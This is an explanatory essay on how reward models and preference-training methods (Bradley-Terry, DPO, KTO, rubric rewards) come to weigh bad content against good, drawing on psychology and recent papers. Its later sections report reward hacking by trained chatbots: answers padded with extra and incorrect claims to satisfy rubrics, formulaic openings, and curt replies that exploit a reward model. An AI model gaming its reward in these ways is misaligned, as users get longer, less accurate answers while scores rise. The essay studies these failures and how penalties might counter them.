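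An asymmetry can arise if undesirable features lose more consistently than desirable ones win. For example, if an undesirable feature loses 95% of its comparisons and a desirable one wins 75%, their weights are −2.94 and +1.10. Undesirable features could well be more decisive, because an insult can make a correct answer lose, while a kind word seldom makes a wrong one win. If a feature never wins, the formula for its weight has no finite solution, and training keeps lowering the weight in smaller and smaller steps until training stops. Raters who always follow a guideline would produce this result even for a minor fault.

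The labels that Revel and colleagues collected for hh-rlhf allow a rough check. Insults appeared in 0.4% of chosen and 1.1% of rejected answers, which gives a weight of about −1.0 if few pairs had insults on both sides. Eloquence appeared in 32% of chosen and 27% of rejected answers. Its weight would be only +0.24 if the eloquence of one answer in a pair were independent of the other's, but two answers to the same prompt probably resemble each other. If both were eloquent in 20% of pairs, the weight would be +0.54.

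The penalty is larger in either case, though nobody has matched an insult and an eloquent style for strength. Insulting answers still won about a quarter of their comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo may have mislabelled some of these, and in others the alternative may have been worse.

### Do raters weigh bad more heavily than good?

A reward model may learn an asymmetry from its raters. If they dislike an unkind remark twice as much as they like an equally strong kind remark, the reward model should learn a penalty twice as large as the bonus.

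Psychologists have found such asymmetries in many areas. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, give the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's valuations of monetary gambles as part of prospect theory, their account of how people choose under uncertainty:

v = (z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain

v = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

Here z is the outcome, z₀ is the reference point from which a person judges gains and losses, and the two numbers are medians across individuals. Under this formula, gaining $50 has a value of 31 units and losing $50 has a value of −70, so a person would need to gain about $126 to offset the loss. The reference point corresponds to the neutral baseline.

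Baumeister, Bratslavsky and colleagues (2001), in *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, argue that the pattern holds across most of psychology. In one diary study they describe, bad events affected both good and bad moods, while good events affected only good moods. Their evidence on first impressions is closer to what raters do. Learning something bad about a new acquaintance usually counts for more than learning something good. They define "stronger" as having larger, more consistent, more varied or more lasting effects. Consistency matters most for a reward model, because it determines the log odds.

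The review has weaknesses that its authors acknowledge. The search wasn't systematic, and it began with about 100 replies to an email sent to members of a psychological society. Many of the studies also compare events of unknown relative size. In a well-known example, lottery winners were no happier about a year later than a comparison group, while people paralysed in accidents were less happy. But nobody can establish that these two events are equal in size. Comparing equal gains and losses of money avoids this problem, at least in objective terms.

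Critics dispute both the principle and its explanation:

- Corns (2018), in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, argues that psychologists should reject the general principle.
- An article in the psychology magazine In-Mind attributes the effect to rarity. On this account, rare things have more impact whether they are good or bad.
- Alves, Koch and Unkelbach, whose work Chicago Booth describes, suggest that people attend to bad information because it is more varied. There are more distinct ways to be bad than to be good.

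An author of the 2001 review replies in *Life is mostly good, despite the greater power of bad things* (British Psychological Society) that the team looked for real exceptions and found none. However, the In-Mind article cites a 2025 paper by Sperlich and Unkelbach on why there is no negativity bias in evaluative conditioning. In evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something after seeing it paired with pleasant or unpleasant things. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) describes the asymmetries as widely observed but theoretically contested.

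These explanations lead to different predictions about reward models. If rarity causes the asymmetry, insults weigh heavily because most answers are polite, and the effect should shrink or reverse in a dataset where most answers are rude. If the cause is instead the variety of undesirable content, the bad examples in the training data are spread over many faults, with few pairs for each, so the reward model would have less evidence about each fault and might learn some of the penalties poorly.

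Neta (2026) reports that some people consistently tend to interpret ambiguous events negatively, while others tend to interpret them positively. A team of raters as small as the 40 or so contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT could therefore lean either way overall.

None of this research measured how people choose between chatbot answers. Suppose the bias is as large as in the money experiments, and raters prefer an answer with a kind word to a plain one 69% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.8 points. An equally strong unkind word would then count 2.25 times as much, so the gap would be 1.8 points and raters would prefer the plain answer to the unkind one 86% of the time. If raters do behave this way, the developer has to decide whether to correct for their bias.

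### The loss pushes equally on both scores

Let p be the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rater's choice, so p = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). The slopes of the loss for the two scores are

∂loss / ∂r_chosen = −(1 − p)

∂loss / ∂r_rejected = +(1 − p)

To lower the loss, training pushes the chosen score up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected score down. The strength of each push is 0.5 when the two scores are equal, 0.12 when the chosen score is 2 points higher and 0.88 when it is 2 points lower.

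The loss can't create an asymmetry by itself. If we swap "chosen" and "rejected" in every pair and multiply every score by −1, all the gaps stay the same, and so does the loss. If a dataset leads to large penalties and small bonuses, the swapped dataset therefore leads just as easily to small penalties and large bonuses. Any asymmetry has to come from the data or from the network that training starts with.

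The loss can still amplify an imbalance in the data, because the push weakens as the gap grows. Suppose the chosen answer is informative and polite and the rejected one is vague and insulting. Once the reward model has learned to subtract 4 points for the insult, the push on this pair is only 0.018, so the model learns little more from it about informative answers. A very reliable good feature would limit what the model learns about bad ones in the same way. But if the most reliable features tend to be bad, the model will learn the penalties first and some of the bonuses will stay small.

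### Chosen and rejected answers in direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on preference pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Several papers report that DPO works mainly by making rejected answers less likely. This apparent asymmetry in the loss depends on the units used to measure it.

DPO compares the chatbot with a fixed reference model, usually a copy from before the training. Let x₁ be the chatbot's probability of writing the chosen answer divided by the reference model's probability, and x₂ the same ratio for the rejected answer. Both start at 1. The loss is

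loss = −log σ(β log x₁ − β log x₂)

so β log x serves as the score. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, derive the slopes:

∂loss / ∂x₁ = −β x₂^β / [x₁(x₁^β + x₂^β)]

∂loss / ∂x₂ = β x₂^β / [x₂(x₁^β + x₂^β)]

The slope for the rejected answer is x₁/x₂ times as steep as the slope for the chosen one. If the chosen answer is now twice as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one half as likely, the ratio is 4. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises that of chosen ones, and that chatbots therefore learn what to avoid more readily than what to write. *SGDPO* (2025) gives the same ratio and draws a similar conclusion.

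The difference disappears on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying each slope by its own x gives the slope for log x:

∂loss / ∂log x₁ = −β x₂^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

∂loss / ∂log x₂ = +β x₂^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)

These are equal and opposite, like the slopes for a reward model's scores. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) derives the corresponding update for a chatbot whose log probabilities depend on a weighted sum of features. Each step moves the weights in the direction of the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's, so the weight on a feature found only in the chosen answer rises as much as the weight on one found only in the rejected answer falls.

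Feng and colleagues' ratio would describe the speed of learning if training adjusted x₁ and x₂ directly. In fact it adjusts the network's weights, and a change in those weights affects both answers at once. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two answers' log probabilities with respect to the weights. After a small step of size s,

change in log probability of the chosen answer = s(|g_c|² − g_c · g_r)

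change in log probability of the rejected answer = s(g_c · g_r − |g_r|²)

The overlap g_c · g_r is large when the answers are similar. With |g_c|² = 4, |g_r|² = 9 and an overlap of 5, both answers become less likely, the chosen one by 1 unit and the rejected one by 4. If the 4 and the 9 are swapped, both become more likely.

The first pattern has appeared in experiments. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen answer's log probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected answer's fell throughout. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that training can reduce the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen answer's, and that the lost probability can go to answers outside the training data. Feng and colleagues' result is theoretical, and they leave experiments for later work.

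A reward model can't fail in this way, because only the gap between its scores matters. The DPO results also aren't evidence about undesirable content, since a rejected answer isn't necessarily bad.

### Setting the asymmetry by hand

KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, is a training method that makes the balance between good and bad an explicit setting. It doesn't need pairs, only single answers that someone has labelled desirable or undesirable. Like DPO, it trains the chatbot directly and uses r = log(chatbot's probability / reference model's probability) as the score. The loss for one answer is

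λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))] if the answer is desirable

λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀)) if it is undesirable

The reference point z₀ is an estimate of how far the chatbot has drifted from the reference model overall. Because of it, the chatbot can't make progress just by raising every answer's score. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how strongly desirable and undesirable examples count, and both are 1 by default. At the same distance from z₀, the push on an undesirable answer is λ_U/λ_D times the push on a desirable one. *SLIME* (2026) presents the weights as a way to handle datasets with many more examples of one type than of the other.

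Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) between 1 and 1.5, where n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable examples. If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U. Although they named the method after research on loss aversion, they recommend giving desirable examples at least as much total weight as undesirable ones. They explain that most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, and add that giving undesirable examples more total weight may work better for preventing toxic answers.

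Their published results support equal weights more clearly than a heavier weight on good examples. They trained a chatbot on equal numbers of good and bad answers, kept the weight on bad answers (λ_U) at 1 and varied the weight on good answers (λ_D). The table shows the chatbot's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| λ_D | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
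|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Accuracy on both tests was highest when the two sides had equal weight, and it fell when either side had much more weight than the other. Scores on two other benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of programming, varied by less than 3 points.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also describe DPO's loss as loss-averse, meaning that it is steeper when the chosen answer is behind the rejected one than when it is ahead. A reward model's loss has the same shape, but it penalizes ranking errors regardless of whether the content is good or bad.

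A reward model trained on pairs has no equivalent of λ_D and λ_U, since the loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A developer can give some pairs more weight than others, but in the one-feature model, giving all the pairs with the feature the same extra weight k has no effect, because ln(kA / kB) = ln(A / B). To change the penalty, the developer has to change the proportion of those pairs in which the feature loses.

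### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Riggs suggests that a reward model gets most of its features from the language model it started as, and that preference training mainly puts them to use. He calls this an unsubstantiated hypothesis. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues provide evidence that the starting model also affects how highly the reward model scores some kinds of content.

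The study used lists of words for two broad kinds of value that psychologists distinguish. "Agency" covers individual achievement, with words such as "success" and "ability", and "communion" covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". When the prompt asked for the best thing ever, in 27 different wordings, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and reward models built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing ever. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In the Gemma group, the ten highest-scoring tokens included an average of five communion words and no agency words. In the Llama group, they included an average of 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

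The language models showed the same difference before they became reward models. Christian and colleagues compared how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each word as an answer. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the original pretrained versions and the versions trained to follow instructions.

To see how large this difference was relative to others, the researchers treated the change from one language model to the other as if a reward had produced it. The earlier formula for the result of ideal reinforcement learning can be turned round to give

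implied reward = log q − log p + a constant for the prompt

where p is Gemma's probability for a word and q is Llama's. On its own, this measure exaggerates differences between tokens that neither model would ever write. If the probabilities are one in a billion and one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the average probability:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p)

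The score for that token falls to about 0.000003. Of more than 85,000 shared tokens, "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

The ten public reward models also differ in their training data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the pretrained model. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings for both. On about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. When they trained on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and about 100,000 pairs were needed to remove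 most of it.

Two results suggest that more data won't always be enough:

- A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion words even more than the Gemma one did. Its differences from the other two remained after training on the largest dataset.
- Two GRM reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly although their developers had used more than 630,000 pairs. Those developers also trained the models to preserve their ability to write text, which may have preserved the bias too. No one has tested this explanation.

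Christian and colleagues used LoRA, a training method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove the differences inherited from the pretrained model with less data.

The base model is only one of several influences. In their earlier study of single-word answers, Christian and colleagues analysed which pairs of reward models ranked tokens similarly. Closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard (coefficient 0.69) predicted similarity much better than a shared base model did (0.05).

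These experiments examine which values score high, but they don't test whether reward models react more strongly to bad content than to good. Agency and communion are both desirable, and the researchers analysed only the virtues in a dictionary of moral terms that also lists vices.

An inherited bias against bad content is still plausible. Developers often build reward models on language models already trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Such a model may give insults a very low probability, and if some of this carries over into the scores, the reward model starts with a penalty that didn't come from its own raters' labels. The opposite could also happen if the language model has a clear internal feature for kindness but doesn't distinguish insults from quotations of insults. The reward model would then learn the bonus for kindness more accurately than the penalty for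 insults.

A controlled experiment could separate the pretrained model's influence from that of the labels. A researcher would build preference pairs in which an unpleasant feature loses 80% of its comparisons and an equally strong pleasant one wins 80%. By the log-odds formula, the weights should be −1.39 and +1.39. Because the labels would be balanced and the loss is symmetric, a consistent difference in size between the measured penalty and bonus would point to the pretrained model. Repeating the training from a pretrained model and from its instruction-following version would show whether earlier safety training had added to the penalty.

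## Written scoring rubrics that reward what is present more than they penalise what is wrong

For open-ended questions, some developers replace the learned reward model with a written rubric, a list of criteria with stated weights. A language model judges an answer against each criterion, and a formula combines its verdicts into a reward. Adding up the weights shows the balance between rewards and penalties.

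*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that about 90% of the weight in one collection of rubrics rewards answers for containing something, and only about 9% for avoiding something. After training on these rubrics, a chatbot met more of the criteria, but judges who didn't see the rubrics mostly preferred its earlier answers. This imbalance is the opposite of an overreaction to bad content, and later experiments suggest that heavier penalties alone don't correct it.

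### Reading the balance from the weights

In the general formula that Mahmoud and colleagues give, g is 1 if the judge finds that a criterion holds and 0 if not. Desirable properties have positive weights w and undesirable ones have negative weights:

reward = [sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] / sum of all |w|

The reward adds up the weights of the desirable properties an answer has and the undesirable properties it lacks, so it runs from 0 to 1.

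Whoever writes a rubric, often another language model, chooses its weights. A gap between two rubric rewards therefore doesn't predict raters' choices the way a gap between two reward-model scores does, and checking whether a rubric's penalty is the right size requires collecting people's choices separately.

Each verdict is a yes/no label, so a criterion such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria" can count as a bonus for honesty or a penalty for fabrication. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore classified criteria by what the judge has to look for. Presence-based criteria require an answer to contain something, while absence-based criteria require it to be free of errors or unwanted content.

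A language model classified 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection. The table also shows how often answers met each kind of criterion before and after training.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
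| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Leaves something out | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

Presence-based criteria penalise some mistakes, since an answer that gets a listed fact wrong earns no points for it. But an invented fact that the rubric doesn't mention often doesn't lower the score.

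HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, is less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the fact that a rubric writer can list the facts, disclaimers and formatting a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach argue that people pay more attention to bad things because they are more varied, but in rubrics this variety seems to result in less weight on them.

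### What happened when a chatbot trained on the rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training favoured those with above-average rewards.

A chatbot can also raise its reward by fooling the judge, so the researchers used a weaker and a stronger judge in separate runs and checked their verdicts with a panel of three more capable models. In medicine, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the weaker judge newly credited early in training, and 65% at the end. For the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. The run with the stronger judge therefore shows faults in the rubrics themselves more clearly.

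In that run, the share of criteria met rose from 29% to 43%, and nearly all of the gain came from presence-based criteria. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The panel preferred the trained chatbot's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original chatbot's answers on 78.4% when judging without it. On a 1–7 scale, the panel's average rating for completeness rose from 4.6 to 5.6, but its average ratings fell for factual correctness (4.9 to 4.0), conciseness (5.7 to 2.8) and overall quality (4.9 to 3.9).

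The researchers also followed individual prompts through training. When answers to a prompt met more presence-based criteria, they tended to contain more claims (correlation 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (−0.01). The extra errors seem to come mainly from the larger number of claims.

Mahmoud and colleagues say that this evidence is correlational and doesn't establish that the imbalance caused the decline. They also trained each version only once. The panel was sensibly told to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, but this instruction favours the original chatbot's shorter answers and may have contributed to the result.

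Overall quality fell much less on HealthBench prompts, by 0.24 points compared with 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the chatbot never trained on those rubrics, and the panel didn't see them when rating quality, so their balance can't explain the smaller fall.

### How large would the penalty have to be?

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The rubric gives 1 point for each of five facts and w points for recommending nothing harmful. A long answer states all five facts but recommends an adult dose of a painkiller. A short answer states three of the facts and makes no mistakes. Their rewards are

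long answer = 5 / (5 + w)

short answer = (3 + w) / (5 + w)

| Penalty weight w | Share of total weight | Long answer | Short answer | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 9% | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 38% | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 55% | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

When avoiding harm carries 9% of the weight, close to the absence-based share in RubricHub, the dangerous answer easily outscores the safe one. The safe answer scores higher only if w, the points for avoiding harm, exceeds 2, the value of the dangerous answer's two extra facts. If the rubric listed ten facts and the dangerous answer stated all of them, w would have to exceed 7. A very large w also rewards empty answers, which get all w points for being harmless. If no criterion covers the error, changing the weights can't penalise it.

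Some researchers avoid this trade-off by letting a serious failure cancel the points for everything else. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer clearly fails an essential criterion. *V-Rubrics* (2026) withdraws the credit for the answer and its good features when the judge confirms a listed pitfall. The long answer then scores 0 however many facts it contains, but one mistaken verdict by the judge can also remove the reward for a good answer.

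### Do heavier penalties work in practice?

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested heavier penalties on the same chatbot and medical prompts. In one version, a language model raised the weights of the absence-based criteria. In another, the researchers added two general criteria requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. The last column shows how often GPT-5.4, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained chatbot to the original.

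| Reward | Criteria met | Sentences both correct and necessary | Length (characters) | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Heavier absence-based weights | 36.4% | 24.2% | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Precision included | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

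Neither kind of penalty helped much. The successful version combines R, the weighted share of criteria met, with precision (P), the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary:

reward = 2PR / (P + R)

If an answer meets 80% of the criteria but only half of its sentences pass, its reward is 0.62. Every useless or false sentence lowers P, even if nobody foresaw that fault. Once an answer has failed a yes/no criterion, however, getting worse in that respect doesn't lower its reward further, which may be why the two general criteria had so little effect.

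Precision can also penalise good content. A sentence counts as necessary only if it contributes enough to the listed criteria, so a true and useful warning lowers the reward if the rubric's author forgot to include it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes most of the problem to adding up the points, which lets a chatbot make up for a missed decision by adding easy items. The researchers edited the original chatbot's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without analysing it raised the standard reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless, risky test had almost no effect, because no criterion forbade it.

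They then trained a smaller chatbot, Qwen3-4B, and scored it on physicians' criteria that weren't part of the training. The original chatbot scored 54.1, and the one trained on the ordinary sum scored 26.0. Changing the weights gave 25.3. Grouping the same criteria, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, gave 34.9. The full method also rewrites the groups and adds clauses that void a group if the answer fails in a specified way. It gave 36.8, or 34.5 without those clauses. In this test, grouping the criteria raised the score more than adding penalties did, but every trained version scored well below the original chatbot.

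The damage also depends on the subject. Without a rubric, two judge models preferred the original chatbot in medicine and the trained one in dialogue and creative writing. They disagreed on which was better in science.

### Finding new penalties during training

A rubric's author has to foresee what will go wrong. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, look for faults while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, keeps an ordinary reward model trained on preference pairs and subtracts penalties from its score:

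reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties the answer triggers

If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, one penalty lowers an answer's predicted chance of beating an otherwise equal answer from 50% to 38%. Four penalties lower it to 12%.

The list of penalties changes as the chatbot does:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and whether each is above or below the average for its prompt.
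2. It looks for a flaw that high-scoring answers share, since the reward model already discourages the flaws of low-scoring ones. It describes the flaw in a form that a judge can check in a single answer. The flaw must appear in answers to at least two prompts.
3. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it.
4. A smaller model checks every new answer against the list. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it.

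Baldo and colleagues tried this on counselling replies and short stories, using separate benchmarks to measure quality.

| Task and training | Best quality score | Quality near the end | Reward model's score near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling (scale 1 to 6), reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories (scale 0 to 100), reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
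| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". Because GLM 5.2 also judged the benchmarks, the results could have favoured its own penalties, but two other judge models found similar or larger gains in counselling.

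About half of the improvement in counselling came from natural, unformulaic language, one of the benchmark's five measures. Clinical accuracy improved much less, by 0.19 points. The results therefore mostly concern verbal habits, not dangerous advice. The researchers compared Dynalize only with training without penalties, so it may do no better than a fixed list written in advance.

They also tried correcting the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 preference pairs that favoured answers without the penalised flaws. The chatbot still learned to exploit the reward model, mostly in new ways. For example, it would end a conversation with a reply as short as "Night.", perhaps because so many of the earlier penalties had targeted wordiness.

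Penalties chosen this way can also lower the scores of good answers. GLM 5.2 was instructed not to penalise genuine quality and to return an empty list when in doubt, but some of its 20 counselling penalties are questionable. One penalises remarks softened by phrases such as "tell me if this misses the mark", although Zhou and colleagues found that hedges can help people judge when to rely on an answer. Five others concern explanations of why a symptom matters or how an exercise works. If several of these were active together, an answer could lose a point or more for a single useful explanation.

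Some penalised habits are harmless in a single reply. Beginning with "Okay" is a fault only when most replies do it, but the judge scores one reply at a time and penalises every instance. Clinical psychologists supplied the preferences behind the counselling reward model, so a mistaken penalty could overrule their judgement. Showing psychologists pairs of replies that differ only in the penalised habit would reveal which penalties they agree with.
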